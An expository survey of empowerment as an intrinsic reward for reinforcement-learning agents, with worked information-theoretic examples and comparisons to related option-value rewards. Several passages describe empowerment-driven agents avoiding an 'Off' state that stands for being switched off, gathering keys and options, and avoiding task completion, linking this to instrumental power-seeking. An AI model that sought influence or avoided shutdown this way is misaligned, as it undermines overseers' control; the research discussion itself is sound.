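# Empowerment as a deliberate objective in model-based agents, and its relation to power-seeking

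## Agents that learn a model of the world and reward themselves

Empowerment is a measure of how much an agent's actions can change what it later observes. A robot in an open room has more of it than the same robot wedged in a corner, and a robot with a flat battery has none. Since 2005, some researchers in artificial life and artificial intelligence have used the measure as a reward. They give the agent no task and let it move towards situations where its actions make a difference, hoping that it will explore, stay upright and avoid dead ends. Such an agent could also be described, less charitably, as a machine built to gather influence. A separate body of theory concerns when agents with quite different goals would gather influence anyway.

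Most of this work now takes place in reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which an agent learns by trial and error which actions bring reward.

### A corridor with five cells

*Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2024) introduces the field's vocabulary with a corridor of five cells, labeled here Off, 1, 2, 3 and Goal. The agent's state is the cell it occupies, and in every state it has two actions, Left and Right. A transition probability is the chance that an action taken in one state leads to a particular next state. In the plain corridor, Right leads from cell 2 to cell 3 with probability 1, but in a slippery corridor it might lead to cell 3 with probability 0.9 and back to cell 1 with probability 0.1. Off and Goal are absorbing states, which no action can leave. Off can stand for being switched off, broken or dead.

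The reward is a number that the agent receives at each step, here 1 for entering Goal and 0 for everything else. A policy is a rule that gives an action, or a probability for each action, in every state. The discount rate, written γ, is a number between 0 and 1 by which a reward is multiplied for every step the agent has to wait. Together, these parts make up a Markov decision process. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action.

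The value of a state is the discounted total of reward that an agent can expect from there. Under the best policy, values obey a recursion known as Bellman's equation:

V(s) = max over actions a of [ R(s, a) + γ · expected V(next state) ]

With γ = 0.9, the best policy in the plain corridor is to always move Right. Cell 3 is worth 1, cell 2 is worth 0.9 and cell 1 is worth 0.81. With γ = 0, only cell 3 has any value, and an agent in cell 1 is indifferent between Off and cell 2. With γ = 1, all three cells are worth 1, and an agent in cell 2 can move left, come back and still collect the same reward.

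### Two uses for a world model

An agent seldom starts out knowing the transition probabilities. A model-based agent learns them, or receives them from a designer, and uses them to choose or train its behaviour. The learned part is its world model, which *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) describes as an internal model used to improve a policy by predicting the results of actions. Keller, Kutscher and colleagues (2026), in *Building World Models from Intrinsic Motivation*, trace the idea to Kenneth Craik, who proposed in 1943 that an organism with a "small-scale model" of the world in its head could try out alternatives before acting.

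An agent can use such a model for receding-horizon planning. It searches through possible futures up to a fixed number of steps, takes the first action of the best one, observes the resulting state and plans again. In cell 1 of the corridor, Goal is three steps away, so a planner that looks only two steps ahead finds zero reward on every route and has no reason to avoid stepping into Off. Looking further ahead takes more computation. With two actions, there are 8 routes of three steps and about a million of twenty. Planners therefore often stop early and estimate the future value of the state where they stop.

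A planner's choice can also depend on whether it accounts for later observations. Murphy gives a case in which one action yields a guaranteed reward of 20, while the other leads with equal probability to one of two rooms. In each room, one further action yields 30 and the other yields nothing, but the rewarding action differs between the rooms. If the planner must fix both actions in advance, the gamble has an expected reward of only 15, so it takes the 20. A planner that expects to see which room it has reached can get 30, because it can leave the choice of second action until then.

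The other way to use a world model is to train a policy on imagined trajectories, which are sequences of states and actions that the model generates. Dreamer is the standard example. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2023) presents its third version. Dreamer's world model compresses each observation into a compact code and predicts the next code, the reward, and whether the episode will continue. Starting from situations stored in memory, it simulates 16 steps at a time. One network, the actor, picks the actions, and another, the critic, estimates the rewards beyond the sixteenth step. The actor learns from the predicted rewards and the critic's estimates. In the real environment, the actor picks actions without lookahead. With Dreamer's discount rate of 0.997, a reward 230 steps away still counts half as much as an immediate one. Using one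 fixed configuration, Dreamer outperformed specialised algorithms across more than 150 tasks. It was also the first algorithm to collect diamonds in the video game Minecraft from scratch, without human demonstrations.

A planner adapts at once when its goal changes because it computes each action anew, but it is slow, and errors in the model affect every decision. A trained policy acts quickly but has to be retrained when the reward changes. Murphy adds an advantage of planning that is directly relevant to empowerment: a designer can train the world model on data without rewards and decide later what the planner should maximise.

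Both methods fail where the model has too little training data. The agent's behaviour determines what data the model gets, so the agent needs a way to find places worth learning about.

### Rewards that need no task

The task itself may provide reward too rarely. *A survey on intrinsic motivation in reinforcement learning* (Aubret, Matignon and Hassas, 2019) gives the example of the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, where the player gets no reward until it picks up an object or reaches the exit of a room, and random play almost never gets that far. The corridor has the same problem on a small scale. An agent that starts in cell 1 and tosses a coin for each move reaches Goal before Off one time in four. If the corridor has 101 cells, the chance drops to one in a hundred.

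Designers can add intermediate rewards by hand, but these often encourage the wrong behavior. For example, a football-playing agent that earns a bonus for touching the ball may learn to tap it repeatedly. A bonus equal to γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), where s′ is the next state and Φ is any fixed score on states, is safe because it leaves the best policy unchanged. A bonus simply for being in a high-scoring state may change the best policy.

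An intrinsic reward is one the agent computes from its own experience or model, without an external task. Aubret and colleagues compare it to a student who does mathematics homework out of interest while a classmate does it for the grade. Intrinsic rewards help when task rewards are sparse, and they also let an agent learn before anyone has chosen a task. Keller and colleagues studied the second use. Their Dreamer agents first explored for at least a million steps, using a policy trained on intrinsic reward in imagined trajectories. A separate policy then learned the task, and the researchers judged each intrinsic reward by how useful the resulting world model was.

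They sort 24 such rewards into three families. The first, curiosity, rewards the agent for what its model fails to predict or for what the model learns. Rewarding surprise alone leads to the well-known noisy-TV problem, in which the agent may stop in front of a screen of static because static stays surprising forever. Rewarding the agent for reducing its uncertainty avoids this, because the agent can't learn to predict static and so gets no reward for watching it.

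State coverage (Keller and colleagues call it entropy) rewards an agent for visiting places it has rarely seen. On a small grid, the bonus can be one divided by the square root of the number of visits to a cell, which gives 1 on the first visit and 0.1 on the hundredth. In larger worlds, where an agent never sees exactly the same image twice, the distance from the current observation to the nearest earlier ones serves as the bonus instead.

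Competence objectives reward the agent for being able to bring about different outcomes reliably. They include skill discovery, in which the agent learns a set of behaviours that an observer could tell apart by their results, and empowerment. Rewards for curiosity and coverage depend on the agent's history and fade as the world becomes familiar. Empowerment depends instead on what the agent could do from its present state, as Salge, Glackin and Polani (2014) explain in *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation*, so it continues to reward the agent when there is nothing left to learn. An agent that seeks empowerment may therefore have good reason to stay in a room it already knows, or to keep the door open.

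Competence rewards have a weak record of preparing agents for unknown tasks. *URLB* (2021), a benchmark for agents that pretrain without rewards, found that competence methods performed worse than the other two families. Five years later, Keller and colleagues found that curiosity performed best overall. On simulated movement tasks with body-sensor readings, many of the rewards produced agents as good as those trained on the task itself. In Craftax, a Minecraft-like game that the agents saw as images, the best reached 51 per cent of the performance of agents trained on the task, and many coverage and competence methods gave no benefit. The researchers suspect that estimates of mutual information, which most competence rewards depend on, become unreliable with images. Empowerment therefore needs a justification other than exploration.

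### Entropy and mutual information

Entropy measures uncertainty. For a variable X whose values x have probabilities p(x), it is H(X) = −Σ p(x) ln p(x), measured in nats because the logarithm is natural. Entropy is 0 when one outcome is certain, ln 2 ≈ 0.693 nats (one bit) when two outcomes are equally likely, and ln 10 ≈ 2.303 nats when ten are equally likely.

Mutual information measures how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. For an action A and the next state S′ it is

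I(A; S′) = H(S′) − H(S′ | A)

where the last term is the uncertainty about the next state that remains once the action is known. Suppose that the agent stands in cell 2 and tosses a fair coin between Left and Right. In the plain corridor an onlooker who does not know the action has 0.693 nats of uncertainty about the next cell, and one who does know it has none. The mutual information is 0.693 nats. Other versions of the situation give other results.

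| Situation | H(S′) | H(S′ given A) | I(A; S′) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cell 2, plain corridor | 0.693 | 0 | 0.693 |
| Cell 2, wrong direction one time in ten | 0.693 | 0.325 | 0.368 |
| Cell 2, direction random whatever the action | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0 |
| Off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Cell 2, plain corridor, agent always picks Right | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When the direction is random, the agent visits as many different cells as in the plain corridor but has no control over which ones. Belikov (2026), in *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning*, interprets the formula's first term as favouring a variety of futures and the second as penalising futures that the agent cannot predict from its action. Television static therefore scores zero, because the agent's actions do not affect it.

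The agent that always picks Right also scores zero, although it could have gone Left, because mutual information under a given policy reflects the influence that the agent actually exerts. Empowerment is the largest mutual information that any choice of action probabilities would give from that state, so it measures the most influence the agent could exert.

### Where empowerment came from

The idea of empowerment came from biology and board games. Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv, at the University of Hertfordshire, wanted to know how animals learn to behave sensibly when a single mistake can kill them. Evolution gives only sparse feedback, mainly through death. In 2005 they proposed that organisms might have a general-purpose guide to behavior that works for any body in any niche and that an individual can evaluate from its immediate surroundings.

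Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv's *Empowerment* starts with three examples that look unrelated: more sugar around a bacterium gives it time to reach other places, rank in its group gives a chimpanzee a wider choice of mates, and money in the bank lets a person do more things. Othello players had similarly come to count mobility, the number of moves open to them, as an advantage in itself.

Counting actions is too crude because different actions can have the same result. Turning a page with the left hand or the right, for example, leaves the same page in view. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv therefore counted only differences that the agent's own sensors could detect. They used a measure from communication theory, treating the action as the message sent and the later observation as the message received. This measure needs no special rule for death. They note in *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered*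 that if all of a dead agent's actions have the same effect, its empowerment is zero.

The idea that animals follow such a guide was a hypothesis. The 2005 papers tested the measure on simulated agents in grid worlds and included no data from living animals. The proposal was also modest, with the slogan of keeping your options open, everything else being equal. It advised someone who does not know what to do to choose actions leading to "higher status, more power, money and control."

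Most people value those as means. A person saves money because it will help with whatever turns up. AI safety researchers use the term instrumental power-seeking for the same pattern in machines, when an agent gains options or resources because they help with some other goal. An empowerment reward makes the options themselves the goal. In the corridor, an agent rewarded for reaching Goal avoids Off, because it couldn't reach Goal from there, and moves Right from cell 3 into Goal. An agent rewarded for empowerment avoids both Off and Goal, because it can't leave either one, and moves back and forth between the middle cells for as long as it runs.

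## Empowerment defined, with worked numbers

A single action in the corridor moves the agent by one cell, which reveals little about the corridor's shape. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2008), in *Keep Your Options Open*, therefore define empowerment over a sequence of n actions. From state s it is

Eₙ(s) = max over p(a) of I(A; Sₙ | s) = max over p(a) of [ H(Sₙ | s) − H(Sₙ | A, s) ]

where A is the whole sequence, p(a) gives each possible sequence a probability, and Sₙ is the state after the last action. Information theorists call such a maximum a channel capacity. For a noisy telephone line, it is the most information that a sender can reliably get through by choosing signals well.

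The probabilities p(a) are used only to measure empowerment, and the agent need not follow them when it acts. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv compare the measurement to removing the agent's controller and asking what the "empty shell" of its body could do. The actions used in the measurement also have to be independent of everything else, because otherwise correlation could be mistaken for influence. For example, a person who opens an umbrella whenever it rains does not control the weather, even though the two are correlated, and opening it at random times would remove the correlation.

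As with a single action, the first entropy term raises empowerment when outcomes are varied, and the second lowers it when they are unpredictable. An experiment in *Variational Intrinsic Control* (Gregor, Rezende and Wierstra, 2016) shows both effects. The agent saw pictures of two handwritten digits and could raise or lower either digit by one, while the environment picked the handwriting at random from a collection of 60,000 images. That allows 3.6 billion different pictures but only 100 pairs of digits. After training, the agent's empowerment was 4.6 nats, which is close to the natural log of the number of digit pairs (ln 100 ≈ 4.605). The random handwriting adds the same amount to both entropy terms, so it cancels out.

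### Counting reachable states

In a deterministic world, where every action has one result, the second term is zero. This leaves the entropy of the final state, which is largest when all reachable states are equally likely. Empowerment is then the natural logarithm of the number of reachable states, as Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013) show in *Empowerment — an Introduction*.

From cell 2 of the plain corridor, with a horizon of two steps, Left-Left ends in Off and Right-Right ends in Goal, while Left-Right and Right-Left both return the agent to cell 2. The four sequences lead to three states, so the empowerment is ln 3 ≈ 1.099 nats. Giving each sequence a probability of one quarter would yield only 1.040 nats, because the agent would end up back in cell 2 half the time. The maximum is reached when Left-Left and Right-Right each have a probability of one third and the other two sequences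 share the remaining third.

The same count applies to a ten-by-ten maze, the first environment in which Klyubin and his co-authors tried the measure. The agent can move in four directions or stay put, and moving against a wall has no effect. With five steps, empowerment ranges from 2.4 nats in the most confined cells, where the agent can reach 11 cells, to 3.8 nats in the best-connected ones, where it can reach 46.

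Raising e to the power of the empowerment turns it back into a count. With noise, the count may not be a whole number and is best read as the effective number of outcomes the agent can choose among.

### Three states and two actions

*Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems* (Jung, Polani and Stone, 2011) gives a small example with noise, three states and two actions, A and D. In state 1, A keeps the agent in place with probability 0.9 and moves it to state 2 with probability 0.1. D moves it to state 2 with probability 0.8 and to state 3 with probability 0.2. In state 2, A keeps the agent in place and D moves it to state 3. State 3 is absorbing.

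Suppose an agent takes one step from state 1 and is equally likely to choose either action, A or D. The next state is then 1, 2 or 3 with probabilities 0.45, 0.45 and 0.10, so its entropy is 0.949 nats. Once the action is known, the remaining entropy is 0.325 nats for A and 0.500 for D, or 0.413 on average. Subtracting this average from 0.949 gives a mutual information of 0.536 nats. Choosing A slightly less often than D raises the mutual information to its maximum of 0.539 nats.

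The table gives the results for longer horizons as effective numbers of outcomes, cut to two decimals.

| State | Probabilities of the sequences | 1 step | 2 steps | 3 steps | 4 steps | 5 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | all equal | 1.70 | 1.93 | 1.81 | 1.58 | 1.38 |
| 1 | best choice (empowerment) | 1.71 | 2.17 | 2.10 | 2.05 | 2.02 |
| 2 | all equal | 2 | 1.75 | 1.45 | 1.26 | 1.14 |
| 2 | best choice (empowerment) | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
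| 3 | either | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

An agent in state 2 stays there if it chooses A every time and falls into state 3 if it ever chooses D. Of the 32 five-step sequences, 31 contain at least one D. If all sequences are equally likely, the agent almost certainly ends in state 3, and the effective number of outcomes shrinks towards 1 as the horizon grows. Maximising over the sequence probabilities instead gives the all-A sequence a probability of one half, which yields the correct count of two outcomes at every horizon.

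The same flaw appears with a single step if many actions are redundant. Jung and colleagues imagine an agent with 100 actions, of which 99 lead to one state and the last leads to another. If all the actions are equally likely, the mutual information is just over 0.05 nats, which suggests that the agent has almost no influence. The capacity is ln 2 ≈ 0.69 nats, because mutual information is highest when the agent chooses the last action with probability one half. Adding actions that only duplicate the effects of existing ones therefore doesn't increase empowerment.

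State 3 scores zero at any horizon (a count of 1, since e^0 = 1). It is an absorbing state, so every action sequence that starts there also ends there. The final state therefore has zero entropy, and mutual information can't exceed that entropy, whatever probabilities the agent gives the sequences. An agent can also score zero without being stuck, as it did in the corridor with random directions.

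However, an absorbing state counts as an option like any other until the agent enters it. One of the two outcomes available in state 2 is state 3, the equivalent of death. Whether the agent enters state 3 depends on how it uses the measure. The usual rule, described in *Intrinsic Motivation in Dynamical Control Systems* (Tiomkin, Nemenman and colleagues, 2023), is to pick at each step the action whose next state has the highest expected empowerment. In state 2, this rule favours A, which keeps empowerment at 0.693 nats, over D, which reduces it to zero.

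In state 1, with a one-step horizon, expected empowerment is about 0.55 nats after either action, even though D has a one-in-five chance of leaving the agent in state 3 permanently. The higher empowerment available in state 2 almost exactly offsets that risk. With a two-step horizon, A scores clearly higher, at 0.77 nats to D's 0.55. Zero is the lowest possible empowerment, but an agent that maximises the average will still accept some chance of it if the other outcome is good enough.

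### A taxi without fares

Jung and colleagues also computed empowerment for a standard test problem in reinforcement learning, a taxi on a five-by-five grid. Four cells are stops, and a passenger waits at one and wants to get to another. The taxi can try to move in four directions, with a 20 per cent chance of moving at random instead. It can also try to pick up or drop off the passenger, which does nothing unless the taxi is in the right place. The positions of the taxi and the passenger, together with the destination, make 500 states.

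The taxi experiment used a horizon of three steps and no reward. Empowerment ranged from 1.55 to 2.75 nats, or about 5 to 16 effective outcomes. Cells in the middle of the grid generally scored high and corners low. A stop where a passenger was waiting scored higher than it otherwise would. So did cells up to two moves away, because the taxi could reach the stop and still have one action left to pick up the passenger. Once the passenger was in the car, the bonus moved to the destination, so in both cases it favored the place a taxi driver would need to go next.

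The calculation contained no preference for these locations, but the problem's designers had supplied two actions that work only there, and empowerment is higher where extra actions have an effect. A cell with a useless lever would get a similar bonus if the agent could see the lever move. Jung and colleagues drew this map without running an agent on it. Following the map would bring a taxi close to a waiting passenger, but the ability to make a pick-up counts as an option, and making the pick-up removes it. Whether the taxi would finish the trip depends on the empowerment values before and after each such step.

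Dropping off the passenger raised empowerment more than picking them up did. Delivery ends the episode, and the taxi then starts again in the centre with a new passenger, an outcome it could not have reached in time by driving. If delivery had been an absorbing state, as Goal is in the corridor, a taxi rewarded for empowerment would have had an incentive never to deliver a passenger.

### One action, a sequence or a policy

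Different papers use the word empowerment for different quantities. Ji, Lin and colleagues (2026) point out in *Scaling Empowered Agents* that the channel's input is sometimes the next action, sometimes a sequence of actions and sometimes a choice among policies.

With a single action, an agent's empowerment depends only on the neighbouring cells. In the maze, the action has at most five outcomes, so empowerment is at most ln 5 ≈ 1.61 nats. An agent in the middle of a walled three-by-three block of cells reaches this maximum, and so does one in an open field. Their empowerment differs once the action sequences are long enough for the agent in the block to run into the walls.

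A sequence, however, fixes the agent's actions in advance, which engineers call open-loop control. In closed-loop control, each action can depend on what the agent has observed so far. In Murphy's example, an action leads at random to one of two rooms, and the rewarding second action differs between them. If the final observation is only whether the agent got the reward, open-loop empowerment is zero, because every fixed sequence gets the reward half the time. An agent that sees which room it is in can get the reward or avoid it at will, so its closed-loop empowerment is ln 2 ≈ 0.69 nats.

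Gregor and colleagues built a gridworld to show this contrast, with an open square coloured like a chessboard. On cells of one colour, only left and right are safe, and on the other, only up and down. Any other action sends the agent to a corner at the end of a corridor, where it stays stuck for a long time. Moves sometimes fail, so an agent that does not look soon loses track of the colour it is standing on. The researchers computed exact open-loop empowerment for one to six steps. It was low in the square and fell as the sequences grew longer, so an agent maximising it would prefer the corridor by the trap. An agent that looks can cross the square safely, and its empowerment there grows quadratically with the number of steps.

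In a second comparison, the environment pushed the agent in a random direction after each step. On a 25-by-25 grid divided into four rooms, an agent trained to act blindly could reliably reach about 4.7 different states in 25 steps, while one that could react reached 45.9. On an open 6-by-6 grid with 12 steps, the figures were 2.8 and 6.7. These are estimates from training, so some of the gap may reflect how well each agent learned. Still, the results are evidence against what Salge and colleagues expected three years earlier, that feedback would make little difference in most scenarios.

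Closed-loop empowerment needs a different formula, because a reacting agent is itself under the influence of its environment. A driver who brakes at every red light produces high mutual information between the brake and the light without having any control over the light. Abel, Bowling and colleagues (2025), in *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment*, set out the remedy that Philippe Capdepuy, a researcher at the University of Hertfordshire, proposed in 2011. It replaces mutual information with directed information, which counts only the influence of actions on what comes after them:

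I(A → S) = Σ over t of I(A₁…Aₜ; Sₜ | S₁…Sₜ₋₁)

Closed-loop empowerment takes the maximum over all policies that can react to observations. These include policies that ignore what they observe, so closed-loop empowerment is never lower than open-loop empowerment, as Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026) note in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*.

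The formula also changes the channel's output from the final state to the whole path. In a deterministic world, the value becomes the logarithm of the number of distinguishable paths. From cell 2 of the corridor, two steps allow four different paths to three final states, so the result is ln 4 ≈ 1.386 nats instead of ln 3 ≈ 1.099 nats. Numbers from papers that use different outputs aren't directly comparable, even for the same grid.

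### Influence available and influence used

An agent can hold influence without exerting it. *The Geometry of Empowerment* (Ji, Levine and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a hiker who can either climb to a peak from which many trails lead down and stay there, or set off down one of the trails. Staying at the peak maximises what the paper calls potential empowerment, which is the most influence that any set of behaviours could exert from a given state. Effective empowerment is the influence that one particular set of behaviours does exert from that state. Capdepuy had already drawn this distinction in 2011.

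In the three-state table, the rows with equal probabilities show the effective empowerment of an agent that picks sequences at random, and the rows with the best choice show the potential empowerment. In cell 2, the corridor agent that always moves Right has an effective empowerment of zero and a potential empowerment of 0.693 nats.

The two rewards produce opposite movements in a gridworld. On an empty five-by-five grid, potential empowerment is highest in the centre, so an agent rewarded for it walks there and stays. An agent rewarded for effective empowerment learns a set of skills, each a separate policy, that take it from a given starting cell to places as different from one another as possible. If it starts in the centre, these skills lead outwards.

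Ji, Levine and colleagues then add a hallway with a key at its top end, and parts of the grid that the agent can enter only with the key. The agent that maximises potential empowerment starts at the bottom of the hallway, fetches the key and carries it to the middle of the room. The agent fetches the key first, even though the middle is just as central without it, because having the key increases the number of places the agent could later reach, whether or not it ever visits them.

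Skill discovery maximises effective empowerment, usually from a fixed starting state. It therefore teaches an agent many ways to leave that state, but gives it no reason to seek a better one to start from. *The Geometry of Empowerment* notes that recent papers do not always distinguish effective from potential empowerment, although a set of skills can be used to estimate the latter. If the skills from a state lead to clearly different futures, the state's potential empowerment is at least as high as the influence those skills exert. *Scaling Empowered Agents* bases a training method on this fact.

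### How far ahead to look

The horizon can change which state an agent prefers. In the three-state example, with a one-step horizon, state 2 has 2 effective outcomes and state 1 has 1.71. With two steps, state 2 still has 2, but state 1 rises to 2.17 because an agent there now has some ability to choose among all three states. In the corridor, the three middle cells tie at ln 2 with one step and at ln 3 with two. Cell 2 scores higher than its neighbours only with three steps, because the agent can then reach four different cells from cell 2 but only three from its neighbours.

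Nothing beyond the horizon affects the score. With a three-step horizon, a taxi four moves away from a waiting passenger gets no bonus for the pick-up. Klyubin and colleagues observe that in a uniform grid, empowerment grows slowly, roughly with the logarithm of the horizon, but jumps when the horizon is long enough for the agent to reach something it can manipulate.

Some researchers replace the fixed number of steps with a random stopping time. After each step, the process continues with probability γ, which acts as a discount rate. Ji and colleagues applied this to a grid with two halves joined by a narrow door. With γ = 0.5, an average of one step, empowerment was high at the door and in the centre of each half. With γ = 0.95, an average of nineteen steps, it was highest around the door, where the agent could quickly move into either half.

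A very long horizon can erase differences in empowerment between states. Within 100 steps, an agent in the ten-by-ten maze can get from any cell to any other, so every cell scores ln 100 ≈ 4.61 nats and the agent has no reason to go anywhere. Salge and colleagues call this the "Tragedy of the Greek Gods", in which beings who can do everything find no place better than another. Computation usually limits the horizon well before that, since five actions give 3,125 possible five-step sequences and nearly ten million ten-step sequences.

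The timing of the observation matters too. Tiomkin and colleagues define a general form in which the agent acts for a while, waits, and then observes a stretch of the future. In a still gridworld, waiting changes nothing, because the agent stays where its last action left it. When an upright pole is about to fall, a slight push can make a large difference a moment later.

### What the agent senses

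So far the channel's output has been the complete state. In the original definition it is only what the agent's sensors register.

The standard illustration is a box in the middle of an open grid, with a five-step horizon. If the agent can push the box but can't see it, the box doesn't affect empowerment. The agent can reach 61 cells from anywhere, so its empowerment is ln 61 ≈ 4.11 nats everywhere. If the agent can also see the box, its physical abilities are the same, but empowerment rises near the box because two routes to the same cell may leave the box in different places. If the agent can't push the box, empowerment falls near it because the box blocks the way, whether or not the agent can see it.

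Sensors can also be too precise. An agent that remembered all its past actions could tell every action sequence apart by memory alone, and would again score the same everywhere. A similar problem arises in continuous worlds with exact positions, where any two actions lead to at least slightly different states, so nearly every state gets the maximum score. Jung and colleagues therefore add a little random noise to deterministic simulations, which has the same effect as making the agent's sensors less precise. The more noise they add, the larger a difference between states must be to count.

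An empowerment reward needs no task, but a designer can still steer the agent by choosing which sensors the reward counts. *Scaling Empowered Agents* applied empowerment to Crafter, a survival game similar to Minecraft, and counted only the contents of the agent's inventory. Had it included health and hunger, the agent could have earned reward by controlling those levels precisely, for instance by learning to lower its own health. The agent still saw its health and could act on that information, but it was not rewarded for influencing it.

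Empowerment also depends on what the agent knows about its present state. Suppose a coin toss has decided whether the controls in the corridor work normally or in reverse. In cell 2, an agent that knows the result has a one-step empowerment of 0.693 nats, while an agent that doesn't know has zero, because as far as it can tell, either action is equally likely to take it left or right. Klyubin and colleagues prove that extra knowledge of the situation never lowers average empowerment. An outside observer with full access to the state may therefore calculate a higher empowerment for an agent than the agent could calculate for itself.

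## Other rewards for keeping options open

Empowerment is one of several option-value bonuses, which reward an agent for being in states that leave many futures open. Others count reachable states, varied paths, distinguishable skills or attainable goals. On an empty grid, these bonuses mostly rank states similarly, but they differ in how they treat randomness, useless control, and choices the agent can't undo. A small test case illustrates each difference. In all of them, an agent on ordinary floor can move in four directions or stay put.

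The first case is a noisy room. On ordinary floor, the agent's five actions lead to five different cells, so its one-step empowerment is ln 5 ≈ 1.61 nats. In the noisy room, every action moves the agent at random to one of nine cells (its own or one of the eight around it), so its empowerment is zero.

The second case is a panel of ten switches, each with a lamp that shows its position. Nothing else in the world depends on them. The agent can flip one switch per step or wait, so within ten steps it can produce any of 2¹⁰ = 1,024 settings, which gives it an empowerment of ln 1,024 ≈ 6.93 nats. In an endless open field, it can reach only 221 cells in ten steps, or 5.40 nats, so an agent rewarded for empowerment would leave the field and stand at the panel.

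In the third case, a three-by-three room has a one-way door in the middle of one wall, leading to a ten-by-ten room. If the horizon is long enough to reach every cell, an agent in the small room can reach 109 cells (4.69 nats), while an agent that has gone through the door can reach only 100 (4.61 nats). An agent that maximises empowerment will therefore stay in the small room.

Within two steps, the agent can reach 11 cells from the cell in front of the door, 9 from the first cell behind the door and 13 from the interior of the large room. An agent that only compares neighbouring cells therefore stops at the door, while one that adds up empowerment over the long run, with a discount rate of 0.9, goes through it.

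### Counting reachable states

The simplest bonus is the number of states that the agent might occupy after n steps:

DCₙ(s) = number of states s′ with P(Sₙ = s′ | s) > 0

*Learning Altruistic Behaviours in Reinforcement Learning without External Rewards* (Franzmeyer, Malinowski and Henriques, 2021) uses the term "discrete choice" for the number of states an agent has any chance of reaching. In a deterministic world, the logarithm of this number equals empowerment, provided the agent's policy gives every action some probability, so the two measures give the same results for the switches and the door. In the noisy room, discrete choice wrongly scores the noisy floor above ordinary floor, with nine possible cells against five, because it counts a cell the agent reaches by accident once in a million tries as much as one it can reach at will.

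*On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) defines a stricter set, the states that the agent can reach with probability 1. This set excludes every cell in the noisy room. However, if moves on ordinary floor fail one time in a hundred, it also excludes the neighbouring cells and contains only the agent's own cell. The same failure rate would lower empowerment only from 1.61 to about 1.56 nats.

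A reward can also count the different views an agent could reach. In *Intrinsically motivated collective motion* (2019), each member of a simulated flock perceives the others on a simple retina and moves to maximise the number of different views it could reach within a time limit. The agents align and stay together, much as birds do. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) instead rewards each agent for its own empowerment, and the group splits into bands heading in opposite directions. The two simulations also differ in their actions and sensors, so the reward may not fully explain why the groups behave differently.

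### Entropy of states and paths

Franzmeyer and colleagues also use the entropy of the future state, H(Sₙ | s), under the policy that an agent actually follows. This is the first term of the empowerment formula without the second. An observer can estimate it by watching another agent, whereas empowerment requires a simulator and knowledge of the agent's actions. However, it includes all the randomness in the environment, which the second term would subtract. In the noisy room the entropy is ln 9 ≈ 2.20 nats, more than the 1.61 nats available on ordinary floor.

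Other researchers measure the entropy of whole paths. Wissner-Gross and Freer (2013), in *Causal Entropic Forces*, define it for a physical system that starts in state x₀ and moves for a time τ:

S(x₀, τ) = −k Σ over paths of P(path | x₀) ln P(path | x₀)

Here k is Boltzmann's constant, which converts the entropy into physical units, and the sum becomes an integral for continuous motion. A force F = T ∇S then pushes the system in the direction where S rises fastest, with a strength set by T. In simulation, this force drove a particle to the centre of its box and made a cart swing up a hanging pole and balance it.

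The entropy covers everything that moves, including objects the force doesn't act on. In one puzzle, the force acted on a large disc, and a small disc was stuck in a tube too narrow for the large one. The large disc knocked a third disc into the tube and freed the small one, which could then move in more ways. But the variety of paths comes from random jostling, and the force vanishes if the system and its surroundings are deterministic. The formula doesn't distinguish changes the system could control from those it couldn't.

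The maximum occupancy principle is a version for agents that choose actions. Ramírez-Ruiz, Grytskyy and colleagues (2022), in *Complex behavior from intrinsic motivation to occupy future action-state path space*, define the value of a state as

V(s) = expected Σ over t of γᵗ [ α H(A | sₜ) + β H(S′ | sₜ, aₜ) ]

Maximum occupancy rewards the unpredictability of the agent's actions and, with weight β, the unpredictability of their results. Empowerment instead subtracts uncertainty about results. *Intrinsic motivation as constrained entropy maximization* (Kiefer, 2025) treats both as ways of maximising entropy under different constraints. In empowerment, the constraint is that outcomes remain controllable.

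In the noisy room, an agent that picks its five actions evenly earns 1.61α + 2.20β per step, compared with 1.61α on ordinary floor. It is indifferent between the two when β = 0 and prefers the noisy room when β is positive. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues tested this in a grid of four rooms, one of them noisy, where the agent had to visit food sources to stay alive. The agent spent more time in the noisy room as β rose. It spent less time there as γ rose, because an agent that can't control its movements can't reliably reach food, and if it starves it earns no further entropy reward.

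The same term explains a result they present as a basic form of altruism. An agent could open or close a fence around a pet that wandered at random. The fence was open about half the time with β = 0 and nearly always with β = α. The pet's random steps add to the entropy of the next state, just as static would.

Maximum occupancy also rewards actions that do nothing. At the panel, the agent has eleven actions instead of five, so it can earn α ln 11, or about 2.40α, per step. If someone disconnected the lamps so that the switches had no detectable effect, empowerment at the panel would drop to zero, but the agent could still earn 2.40α. A common variant rewards a policy for staying close to a uniform default instead of rewarding entropy. This subtracts the logarithm of the number of available actions from the entropy, which removes the preference for states with more actions.

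Counting paths instead of final states reverses the result for the one-way door. With each extra step, the number of paths grows about 3.8-fold in the small room and 4.8-fold in the large one, where walls block fewer moves, so the large room offers more paths over a long horizon. The optimal maximum-occupancy policy also gives every available action at least a small probability, so the agent eventually goes through any door within its reach.

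### Skills that an observer can tell apart

Skill discovery uses mutual information, like empowerment, but between a skill z, which the agent chooses with probability p(z), and its outcome. Variational intrinsic control, the method of Gregor and colleagues, maximises I(Z; S_f | s₀), where s₀ is the starting state and S_f the state in which the skill ends. The reward is

r = ln q(z | s₀, s_f) − ln p(z)

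where q is a learned guess, based on the final state, about which skill the agent was following. With 30 equally likely skills, a confident correct guess earns ln 30 ≈ 3.40 nats, and a guess no better than chance earns nothing.

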